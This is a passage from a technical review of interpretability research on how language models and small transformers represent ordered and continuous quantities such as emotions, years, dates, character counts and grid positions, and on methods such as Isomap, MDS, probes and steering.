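Mistral's 17 aligned layers include all of the last 14, and LLaMA's are mostly late too. This supports the correspondence part of the hypothesis, which predicts that positions will agree better with a known variable in later layers. Almost every layer in Gemma is aligned, which leaves little room for such a trend. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so 14 aligned layers in a row are much weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

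A second distance measure casts doubt on the trend in Mistral. Choi and Weber averaged the activations for each emotion and calculated the cosine distance between the averages. They again found emotions grouped by meaning, and the maps broadly aligned with the ratings across all layers. Mistral's early layers may therefore have looked unaligned only because the probes there were barely better than chance, which made the distances noisy. Alignment before the first layer would not be surprising. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) cites a finding that valence, though not arousal, is among the leading principal components of static word embeddings, which involve no layers.

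Repeating the comparison on UMAP maps made from the probe distances gave closely matching results for Gemma and LLaMA, but Mistral's count fell from 17 to 10. Sixteen points are very few for UMAP, so the projection could have caused that drop.

### Does Isomap unroll a V?

Isomap had a clear advantage over classical MDS only when the map had a single dimension. Its trustworthiness was then higher by a median of 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral, which is large given that random neighbourhoods score about 0.5. Llama also improved. In two to eight dimensions the differences were generally below 0.03, and in two dimensions Mistral's Isomap maps were slightly worse on average.

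Choi and Weber suggest that Isomap unrolls the V into a line from negative emotions through neutral to positive ones. Isomap produced a similar line when they applied it to the human ratings.

This explanation works only if the V is steep, because otherwise Isomap has no fold to undo. Suppose neutral is at (0, 0), two positive emotions are at (1, 1) and (2, 2), and two negative ones are at (−1, 1) and (−2, 2). The widest direction is horizontal, so classical MDS already puts the five in the right order in one dimension. If the arms are twice as steep and end at (2, 4) and (−2, 4), the widest direction is vertical, and classical MDS puts each positive emotion on top of a negative one.

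The V could also come from the distance measure. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so two emotions that are already easy to separate can't get any further apart. For example, suppose five emotions lie on a straight line, one step apart, but the measured distance never exceeds two steps. Classical MDS then places them at

(−0.94, 0.72), (−0.94, −0.20), (0, −1.03), (0.94, −0.20), (0.94, 0.72)

This is a U with the middle emotion at the bottom, although the emotions lie on a straight line. In one dimension, classical MDS puts the first two emotions at one point and the last two at another. Isomap recovers the line if it links only adjacent emotions. A ceiling on the distances can therefore produce both the bend and Isomap's advantage in one dimension.

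The cosine check is some evidence against this, because one minus the cosine exaggerates large angles relative to small ones instead of capping them. But it isn't decisive, because the R² combines valence and arousal, so a map could pass mainly on valence, without any bend. Choi and Weber also found a V in brain recordings from 123 people watching emotional film clips, but those distances again came from classifier accuracy.

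Isomap's gain over classical MDS may also come partly from tuning. Choi and Weber chose the number of neighbours that gave Isomap the highest trustworthiness, while classical MDS has no such setting. With 16 to 20 points, the best of several Isomap results could be noticeably better by luck. Tuning alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because it brought no comparable benefit in two dimensions. Repeating the procedure on shuffled distances would show how much it does explain. Choi and Weber used shuffled distances to test the eigenvalues of their maps, but not to test this gain.

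They also give only one median gain per model, rather than one per layer. Even if the gain reflects a real curve, these figures don't show whether the curve is clearer in early or late layers.

### Ratios of geodesic to straight-line distance

Choi and Weber also divided geodesic distances by straight-line distances. The ratios ran from 1.00 at the tenth percentile to 1.80 at the ninetieth in Gemma, and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. They interpreted this as modest curvature in an almost Euclidean space.

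Mistral's figures imply routes along links that are shorter than the direct distance. This is possible because Isomap was given scores for how separable two emotions are, written |d′|, and such scores need not behave like distances in space. In psychology, d′ usually means the distance between the centres of two overlapping groups in standard deviations. On that scale, an accuracy of 69% corresponds to a d′ of 1, and 89% corresponds to 2.5. For example, a probe might separate anger from annoyance and annoyance from disapproval with 69% accuracy each, and anger from disapproval with 89% accuracy. The route from anger to disapproval through annoyance would then have length 2, while the direct distance would be 2.5, so the ratio would be 0.8.

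Classical MDS can also push the ratio below 1. If the table has eigenvalues λₖ and eigenvectors vₖ after double centring, the squared distance between emotions *i* and *j* is

Dᵢⱼ² = Σₖ λₖ (vₖᵢ − vₖⱼ)²

If the distances in a table can't all be straight-line distances between points, some of its eigenvalues are negative. Choi and Weber set these to zero, which removes negative terms from the sum and makes distances on the full map longer than those in the table. If the straight-line distance is measured on this map, two directly linked emotions have a ratio below 1. This effect is probably small, because negative eigenvalues made up less than 1% of the variance in nearly all layers where the emotions were separable.

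Gemma's higher ratios aren't good evidence of a curve either, because pure noise and points that are all about equally far apart also give high ratios. Gemma's emotions seem close to equidistant. Choi and Weber used the participation ratio, (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ², to measure how evenly the variance is spread over dimensions. Twenty equidistant points would score 19, and Gemma scored about 17. Mistral scored between about 9 and 14, out of a possible 15. These high scores may partly reflect the ceiling on accuracy, which makes distances more alike.

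The ratio also depends heavily on the number of neighbours. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) measured it in four text-embedding models. The average fell from about 2.4 with 10 neighbours to about 1.8 with 30, while the models differed by at most 0.06 at the same setting. Two layers measured with different numbers of neighbours may therefore have different ratios even if their shapes are the same. The number of neighbours can also change the Isomap plot itself. In a vision-language model studied in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025), a plot of average activations for different concepts lost its structure as the neighbourhoods grew, but the plot for a version of the model trained with a different objective kept its structure.

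Modell and colleagues used the smallest number of neighbours that connected all their points, so they didn't tune that number to the result. This method is reasonable for measuring distances along a curve, but it can't test for gaps because it forces every graph into one piece.

### The comments between emotions

Choi and Weber analysed the comments that the models mislabelled one by one, which comes closer to testing continuity. These comments lay much closer than correctly labelled ones to the probe's boundary between the true emotion and the one the model chose. They were slightly nearer the true emotion in early layers and slightly nearer the model's answer in late layers.

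This suggests that leaving out the misclassified comments made the emotions look more separate than they are. A neighbourhood graph of all the comments might connect groups that are separate in a graph of only the correctly classified ones. But a comment can lie close to the boundary between two emotions and still be far from both groups, because the boundary is a flat surface that extends through thousands of dimensions.

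The distances from the boundary did carry some information about errors. Using the distances from all layers, Choi and Weber predicted whether Gemma's answer was right with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for always guessing the more common outcome. For Mistral, the figures were 85.7% and 82.2%.

They also tested whether following the V produces better text than cutting across it. In LLaMA, they added vectors to the activations during generation to push the text towards anger or joy, either directly or through neutral. Three people rated the 80 resulting sentences. Going through neutral didn't make the angry sentences more coherent. They averaged 2.40 out of 10, compared with 2.47 for the direct route. This is a weak test of the curve, though, since adding two vectors in succession at one layer has the same effect as adding their sum.

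### Other maps of emotion

Other studies also find valence and arousal, but they disagree about where in the network these appear. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* found a stable arrangement of emotions across the middle-to-late layers of its model. It also cites one study in which the geometry of emotions peaked in the middle of the network and another that found a consistent representation in later layers.

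*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) examined only one layer in each model. It found gradients of valence and arousal at layer 7 of Llama3-8B and layer 9 of Gemma2-9B, so these gradients don't require a late layer. However, the method used the emotion labels to guide the projection, which may have made the gradients look tidier.

Studies also disagree about the shape. Choi and Weber compare their V with the circular arrangement, like Russell's, that Sun and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. The two shapes imply different neighbours, because a V separates the most intense positive and negative emotions at its ends, and a circle has no ends. The method may explain part of the difference, since Sun and colleagues subtracted the activations for neutral text from those for each emotion, which puts neutral at the origin instead of at the tip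 of a V.

### Isomap at different depths in other studies

Direct evidence from Isomap is limited. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* presents maps from several depths, with only a visual assessment of them. Its main experiments used a two-layer transformer trained on facts about 2,048 made-up entities arranged in three circular orders. A typical prompt ended with an entity followed by a relation, such as "two places clockwise in the first order". Isomap showed a ring at the relation token but not at the entity token before it. The relation specifies which order the prompt is about, and that information isn't yet available at the entity token, so the ring's absence there reflects missing information rather than a rough early layer.

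The same paper mapped the twelve months at layers 17 to 21 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. The first clear ring appeared at layer 19. In Mamba 2.8B, which has a different architecture, the paper showed layers 36 to 40, and the first clear ring appeared at layer 38. These results are the nearest thing to a direct observation of order emerging with depth. But the activations came from the last token of the prompt, so the ring may only mark the layer by which information about the month had reached that token. In a closely related model, Gupta and colleagues worked with a ring of weekdays at layer 2, at the weekday token itself. A map of twelve months also can't show whether the representation is continuous between them, and the plots stop well before the final layers.

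Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, offer a larger comparison, with numbers. They gave three language models about 2,000 character descriptions, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician, and averaged each character's activations over 40 questions. They then took sets of three characters and checked whether distances between activations correctly showed which of two characters behaved more like the third. Guessing would be right half the time. In the layer chosen for Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and Isomap 65.8%. Their own geodesic distance, which also weights directions by how much characters vary along them, reached 68.2%. They compared depths using only this last measure:

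| Layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 | 63.1% | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| 12–16 | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 20–24 | 65.8% | 65.2% | 64.6% |

The middle layers did best in all three models, followed by the deep layers and then the shallow ones. Xu and colleagues don't give straight-line scores for the shallow and deep layers, so the middle layers may hold more information about character without having a smoother shape.

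Most other layer-by-layer maps, including those in *The Shape of Addition* and those of Ning and colleagues, who used PCA and UMAP, use different projections. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) shows one of the clearest rises and falls. It examined how LLaMa3-8B-Instruct represents which of many documents in a long prompt holds the answer. PCA and UMAP showed tangled points in early layers. In the middle layers, the PCA plots formed a path in the order of the documents, and that order faded in later layers. The average distance between points peaked around layer 20 or 21, close to layer 18, where most document positions were easiest to read from the activations.

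## Years, dates and character counts as curves inside language models

Years, dates and character counts allow a stricter test than emotions because their values have a known order. If a layer arranges years along a curve, researchers can check whether 1943 lies between 1942 and 1944, and whether equal spans of time take up equal lengths of the curve. Language models form such curves, and in at least one case a model clearly uses one. But many of the curves are already present in the first few layers, which fits poorly with the idea that continuity increases towards the output.

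### When distance along a curve has a meaning

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two of them. For years, the distance can be the number of years between two values. For a hierarchy of categories, it can be the number of branches one has to cross. An activation mixes many features, so the theory writes it as a sum:

activation = Σ (strength of a feature) × (unit vector for that feature's value)

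Under the continuous correspondence hypothesis, the unit vector must trace a curve as the year changes over an interval. The vector need not move at an even rate, so one decade could take up most of the curve's length.

A second hypothesis adds distance. It uses cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is just their inner product. If φ(z) is the unit vector for the value z, and d is the distance between two values, then for values that are close together

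cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²)

where g is a smooth function that starts at g(0) = 1 and decreases from there. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart in a straight line. For small d, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Every short step in value therefore covers a proportional step in activation space, with the same constant everywhere. Adding up ever shorter steps gives the theorem:

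length on the representation = √(−2g′(0)) × length on the feature

For example, on a ring of 365 dates with radius 1, dates d days apart have a cosine similarity of cos(2πd/365). The constant is then 2π/365, the arc length between consecutive dates.

Cosine similarity only has to track distance between nearby values, because length along the curve is a sum of short steps. A winding curve can pass close to an earlier part of itself, which makes two distant values look similar but doesn't change lengths along the curve. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure geodesic distances, as Isomap does, rather than straight-line distances between far-apart values.

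### Years in GPT-2 small

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the years of the twentieth century, using activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. To separate the year from everything else in the activation, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

weights = ReLU(E × activation + b)

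reconstruction = Σ weightᵢ × directionᵢ + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the matrix E, the directions and the offsets b and c so that the reconstruction is accurate and most weights are zero. Researchers can then keep only the directions that respond to years and rebuild each activation from those.

Modell and colleagues then linked each point to its 10 nearest neighbours, the fewest needed to connect all the points in one graph. They ranked the points by their distance through this graph from the average activation for 1900. The rank correlation with the true order was above 0.99 by Spearman's measure and 0.97 by Kendall's.

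Equally spaced years did not fit, however, because recent years were further apart on the curve. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Distances between years on that scale had a 0.99 correlation with distances along the curve. The decade from 1989 to 1999 covers log(30/20), or 0.41, while the decade from 1900 to 1910 covers log(119/109), or 0.09. The later decade therefore takes up more than four times as much of the curve.

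The order of the years along the curve is better evidence than the logarithmic fit. Modell and colleagues tried the logarithm after equal spacing had failed, and some scale will always fit an ordered curve, because one can use each year's position along the curve as its value on the scale. The fit of 0.99 therefore mainly shows that a simple formula is enough to describe the spacing.

The sparse autoencoder can also affect the shape that researchers reconstruct. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data containing known shapes, such as spheres and Möbius strips. Some autoencoders gave every point on a shape its own direction, while others described the whole shape with a few shared directions. Autoencoders trained on real activations fell in between, with each direction covering one region. On a curve for temperature,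 for example, one direction responded to cold weather at one end and another to extreme heat at the other. If a researcher overlooks a direction that covers the middle of a curve, the reconstruction can have a gap that isn't in the activations. Goodfire reduces this risk by grouping directions according to how their activity depends on one another, then examining the space that each group spans.

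### Dates and colours in text embeddings

Modell and colleagues also measured distances along the loop of dates in OpenAI's text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. These distances had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distances. Cosine similarity no longer reflected calendar distance for dates far apart, as the theory allows. Colour names followed the order of the colour wheel, but the distances between them supported the theory only weakly.

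These fits describe only part of each embedding, because Modell and colleagues first reduced the vectors to a few principal components. They found clear structure in the components they left out, and they suggest that similarity in the model is more complex than a calendar or a colour wheel can capture.

They also warn that one often has to prune short-circuit links from the graph by hand. This is risky when the true order is known, because removing the links that contradict the calendar produces a graph that agrees with it. A study that prunes should therefore report the correlation before and after.

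### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

A curve can be well ordered without affecting the model's output. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it prose wrapped at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. Although the input doesn't state how many characters each token has, by the third line the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability.

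The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between these averages. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix. A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, so the probe alone would not have revealed that the representation was curved. A method similar to a sparse autoencoder found ten directions, each active along part of the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Rebuilding the activations from these ten directions reproduced the curve with slight kinks.

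The curve's bends keep nearby counts distinguishable in only six dimensions. A straight line would need either very long activations or very small steps to fit 150 counts, and giving every count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. As a side effect of the bends, the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues showed that compressing an ideal circle of 150 points into five dimensions also produces this "ringing".

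The character count is a better candidate for a continuous representation than the days of the week. Probes trained to read the exact count had a root mean square error of about 5 characters, so the activations for 42 and 45 characters probably overlap. But the activations for the seven weekdays that Gupta and colleagues studied had wide empty arcs between them.

The model builds the curve in its first two layers. The embedding of each token reflects its length. An attention layer has several heads, each moving information between tokens with its own weights. Five heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply that number by an average token length of about four characters, and correct for unusually short or long tokens. Each head's output lies close to a straight ray, but the sum of the outputs is curved. These five heads predict the character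 count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

Line width has a curve of its own, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. To compare the two, a head computes a score for the current token *x* and an earlier line break *y*:

score = (Q*x*) · (K*y*)

Gurnee and colleagues describe attention heads they call boundary heads, whose Q and K matrices rotate the curves so that a character count of *i* lines up with a line width slightly larger than *i*. The attention score then peaks when the line is almost full, whatever its width. If the representations were one-dimensional, the score would be the product of two numbers, which keeps growing instead of peaking. One boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets distinguish the two.

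About 90% of the way through the network, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Evidence that the model uses the count

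Gurnee and colleagues first erased the subspace representing the character count at one early layer. This made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. They compared this with erasing random subspaces of the same size.

They then directly changed the model's representation of the character count. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum.", needed ten more. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Swapping the representation of the number of remaining characters in a similar way, later in the computation, also changed the prediction.

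In a third test, the researchers inserted the symbols "@@" into ordinary prose. In listings of changes to computer code, these symbols can mark a place where counting should restart. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the symbols, and the model got worse at predicting the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers inserted at the same positions had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols from code.

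Together, these tests are strong evidence that the model uses the count's position in the subspace. They provide less evidence about the curve itself, because each swap replaces one count with another and skips the values between them.

### When the curves appear and how long they last

Haiku's character-count curve has formed after two layers, and later layers use it to compute other quantities. The curve is an intermediate result, so we shouldn't expect it to become steadily clearer towards the output.

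Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found something similar for dates. Their method starts from a proposed shape, such as a circle, which gives an ideal distance d for every pair of labels yᵢ and yⱼ. It then looks for a linear map W of the activations that minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

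and scores the map on activations it hasn't used. A typical prompt described when three people did something and asked who did it first. Among seven proposed shapes, a circle fitted dates best in all five instruction-tuned models. A logarithmic line fitted durations best, although the durations in the prompts were themselves spaced logarithmically. Scores for different shapes were often close, and a linear map can pick out the circular part of a winding curve while ignoring the rest.

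Whether the circle faded or emerged with depth depended on the token. At the last token of the date, the fit was good in the first layers and worsened with depth. Meanwhile, similar shapes formed at later tokens, though the fit there was noticeably worse. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the fit was best at layer 3 for the date and at layer 6 for the end of the prompt.

The question also changed the shape. When the prompt asked for the only person born in summer, the activations at the end of the prompt formed a cluster for each season. Tiblias and colleagues interpret this as the model reshaping the circle to suit the task. But the question includes the season's name, so the clusters may partly reflect that word.

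To test whether the model used these directions, Tiblias and colleagues added noise at the date token in the first layer. Noise in just two dimensions of their map reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The same noise had less effect at later layers, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens. This shows where the date information is, but not that the dates form a continuous curve, because noise would do similar damage if they formed separate clusters in those two dimensions.

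In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) asked whether the findings about character counts extend to other ordered values. They averaged the activations for each value at every layer of three models and measured the share of variance between these averages that the first principal component explained. The table gives the lowest and highest shares across layers.

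| Variable | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 0.78–0.98 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.65–1.00 |
| Indentation of code | 0.47–0.64 | 0.43–0.52 | 0.46–0.98 |
| Row of a table | 0.44–0.74 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.51–1.00 |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 0.32–0.50 | 0.32–0.52 | 0.37–0.95 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that variables a model can read from a single token form clean one-dimensional curves from the start, while those that depend on several tokens take more dimensions, which attention heads construct along the way. Number size formed no orderly curve, although linear probes could partly recover it.

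However, the measure is a poor test for curves, because two tight clumps score almost 1, while an evenly spaced ring scores 0.5 and five points on a half circle score 0.78. Bracket depth looks more like the clumps. In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, while depth 0 is far away. A model also can't read the depth from the bracket alone, because the same "(" can occur at any depth. Probes for bracket depth reached at least 99% accuracy on training data but only 53–57% on new data. Qwen's sudden jumps to nearly 1 in the middle layers could also come from one value whose average is far from the others. A rising share therefore doesn't show that a representation is becoming more continuous, and it could even reflect a widening gap between clumps.

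### What word statistics produce on their own

Some of these curves don't require a deep network. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that a loop of months and a curve of years can arise from how often words appear near each other. They compared this frequency with what chance would predict:

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

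Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word on its own. Simple word-embedding methods, which learn one vector per word, in effect take the leading eigenvectors of M and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value. Classical MDS computes its coordinates in much the same way.

The key assumption is that the value for two months depends only on the time between them. A toy version with four seasons shows why this produces a loop. Suppose each season has a value of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season. After centring, the two largest eigenvalues are both 0.9, and they give these coordinates:

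winter (0.67, 0), spring (0, 0.67), summer (−0.67, 0), autumn (0, −0.67)

The seasons form a ring in the right order. The remaining eigenvalue, 0.3, adds a third coordinate of 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn, which bends the ring into a saddle. With more values, the coordinates become waves of increasing frequency. The two lowest-frequency waves form the loop, and the others add the ripples that Modell et al. and Gurnee et al. observed.

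Karkada and colleagues tested this on word embeddings from English Wikipedia. Months formed a loop and years an open curve, with small kinks around the world wars, which many articles discuss. When they treated each date as a single word, all 365 dates followed the predicted waves. The loop of months remained after they removed the statistics linking months to one another. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also depend on the season, and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

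A circle of months in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that depth created the circle, though depth can still improve it. For example, "May" is also a verb, which puts its embedding out of place on the circle. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the months without context, this distortion persisted through all the layers. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it faded in later layers. This small case supports the hypothesis that correspondence with a known variable improves with depth.

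The theory does not explain the curve for character counts, because no word stands for the number of characters in the current line and the model has to compute it. In its exact form, the theory predicts equal spacing between years, but in GPT-2 recent decades are spaced further apart. Tokenization can also distort the geometry. Gemma 2 2B tokenizes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar activations, and a neighbourhood graph could link years a century apart.

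### Steering along the curve

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. The usual method moves the activation in a straight line. On a ring of weekdays with radius 1, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. A path along the ring passes through Wednesday and Thursday instead.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They then fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's ordinary output probabilities for the same answers. For each route, they stepped through 50 points and measured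 how far the output probabilities were from the second curve, using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) as the distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*. Lower totals mean more natural outputs.

| | Correlation with output distances: straight line | Correlation with output distances: along curve | Deviation when steering: straight line | Deviation when steering: along curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
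| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curved route, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight one. Near the midpoint of the straight route, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. For ages it was only 0.47 against 0.24, so activations some distance from the curve can produce nearly the same outputs.

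Following the curve is clearly better for reaching intermediate values, partly because it passes through the average activation for every value on the way. It would therefore be surprising if the outputs skipped Wednesday. Straight segments joining the same averages would be a more demanding comparison, since they also pass through every day's average but don't form a smooth curve. Both routes end at the same activation, so the choice doesn't matter if the only goal is for the model to answer "Friday". The method also requires knowing the values and their order in advance, which is easy for ages but, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, much harder for traits such as sycophancy.

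The experiment is weaker evidence that the space between values is meaningful, because it used layer 28, where Gupta and colleagues also found a much smoother response than the stepwise one at layer 2. Ages would be a better test than weekdays because they have many closely spaced values. If steering between neighbouring ages at an early layer also changed the output gradually, the evidence for a continuous representation would be much stronger.

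## Maps that form inside transformers trained on grids and mazes

Language models can place cities roughly where they belong on a map, but this ability may depend little on their layers. Barenholtz (2026) averaged static word embeddings over the words in each place's name in *World Properties without World Models*, and a linear formula predicted latitude and longitude from these averages with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. The activations of Llama-2 reach about 0.9, so the layers add something, but much of the map is already in the word statistics.

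Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial walks avoid this problem. The experimenter knows the true map exactly, and if the place names are arbitrary, any map the model forms must come from training on the moves between places.

### Grids with arbitrary names

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on random walks around 4 by 4 grids. A sequence looks like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef" and continues for 120 steps. Each of the million training sequences gives the places new two-letter names. Because "ab" can be a corner in one grid and a central place in the next, its embedding can't encode its position.

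At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a place's coordinates:

predicted (column, row) = W × activation + b

Training finds the matrix W and the offset b that minimize the squared errors. R², the share of the variance in the coordinates that the predictions account for, rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to 0.93 at layer 8. If all 16 places are equally common, the typical error in each coordinate fell from about one grid step to 0.3 of a step.

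In PCA, the match between the representations and grid position rose with depth and then fell. Position was only noisily visible in layers 1 to 3, but by layer 7 the first two components lined up with the columns and rows. In layers 11 and 12, places clustered by their legal moves instead. The four central places, where every move is legal, formed one cluster, while each corner had its own. This is expected near the output, because predicting the next direction requires only the legal moves. As with the twelve months, 16 places are too few to show whether the representation is continuous.

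Baumgartner and colleagues call the map Cartesian because the probe's directions for columns and rows are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. This is weak evidence, and less convincing than the PCA plot, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04.

They also tested at which layer the model stops needing the earlier direction tokens. The prompts traced loops such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", after which the only correct answer is "aa". They zeroed the activations of all direction tokens except the last at the input to one layer. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards. By layer 8, the remaining tokens hold everything the model needs to close the loop, though perhaps not as coordinates.

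### Training on shortest paths

Baumgartner and colleagues trained two more models to plan routes. The full-tour model received a walk that visited each of the 16 places once, then had to produce the shortest path between two of them. The partial-walk model was the full-tour model trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

The full-tour model gave nearly identical activations to places that mirror each other across the grid's horizontal axis. It solved every problem of the kind it was trained on, but only 3.6% of those that required crossing a 5 by 5 grid from edge to edge. The partial-walk model had a noisy grid in its early and middle layers, which collapsed into columns by layer 12. When the researchers zeroed the past direction tokens, both models' accuracy recovered gradually with depth, without the sudden jump at layer 8.

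The researchers conclude that exploration encourages a general map, while training on shortest paths encourages shortcuts. But the models also differed in how much feedback they received, which may matter as much as exploration. The random-walk model learned from every step of a long walk, and each return to an earlier place tested whether it had kept track of its position. The planning models learned only from the final path, which is four places long on average.

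*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) introduced transformers trained on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later examined these models' activations in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the model trained on random walks, compared with 12.7% in the model trained on shortest paths.

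The random-walk model had 39 times as much training data and was much larger, which could explain part of this gap. But a third model, trained on slightly varied shortest paths, was as large as the random-walk model and had more than a third as much data. Its figure was only 17.1%, so the type of route probably matters too. Random walks cover all legal moves at an intersection, whereas shortest paths mostly show the moves that lead towards a goal.

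Training a transformer on random walks doesn't guarantee that it learns a map useful for planning. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024), a plain transformer trained on walks through rooms where different places can look alike predicted the next observation with 99% accuracy but failed to find short paths.

### Mazes with permanent names

An earlier study, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), found information about position in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Each cell had a fixed token, such as "(1,3)", which the model received as a single symbol without access to the digits. After training, cells close together in the grid had similar embeddings, although this relationship held only over short distances.

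Each prompt listed the maze's connections in random order, followed by a start and a target. The researchers trained a separate probe for each possible wall, using the activation at the single token just before the path. In their best model, which had 12 layers, these probes were most accurate at layer 2 and got worse in later layers. The average accuracy is somewhat inflated because the outer walls are always present. A smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, had no clear linear map of the walls. It reached the target in 87% of such mazes, but often by going through walls.

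In the mazes, cells have permanent names, so training can store each cell's position in its embedding. The connections change from maze to maze, but the prompt lists them all, so one or two layers of attention can collect them. On a grid with new names, the layers have to combine a long chain of moves to work out where a place is.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes an even simpler computation. Its transformers had one or two layers and received only moves as input, from walks that had to end at a set point. The first attention layer averaged the moves. After right, right and up, for example, the average is (2/3, 1/3), which is the walker's position divided by the number of steps. The rest of the network then transformed this map into probabilities for the next move. The depth at which a map appears therefore seems to depend on how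 hard position is to compute, and the best map is not generally in the last layers.

### Vocabulary size and data

Even when each position always has the same token, a map may form only partially. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined a transformer that another team had trained on 20 billion tokens of planetary orbits. That team divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The embeddings started out random, so those of adjacent bins were initially no more alike than those of distant bins.

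After training, a linear probe predicted the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of 0.86. Over this range, that means a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, or about 750 bins. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the embeddings, it broke into four clouds. The model had learned the rough layout but not which bins were neighbours. A linear probe can therefore reach a high R² even when the neighbourhood graph is badly scrambled.

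To find out what controls the map's quality, they trained small transformers on sine waves, with V bins and D training tokens. The result fitted the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33

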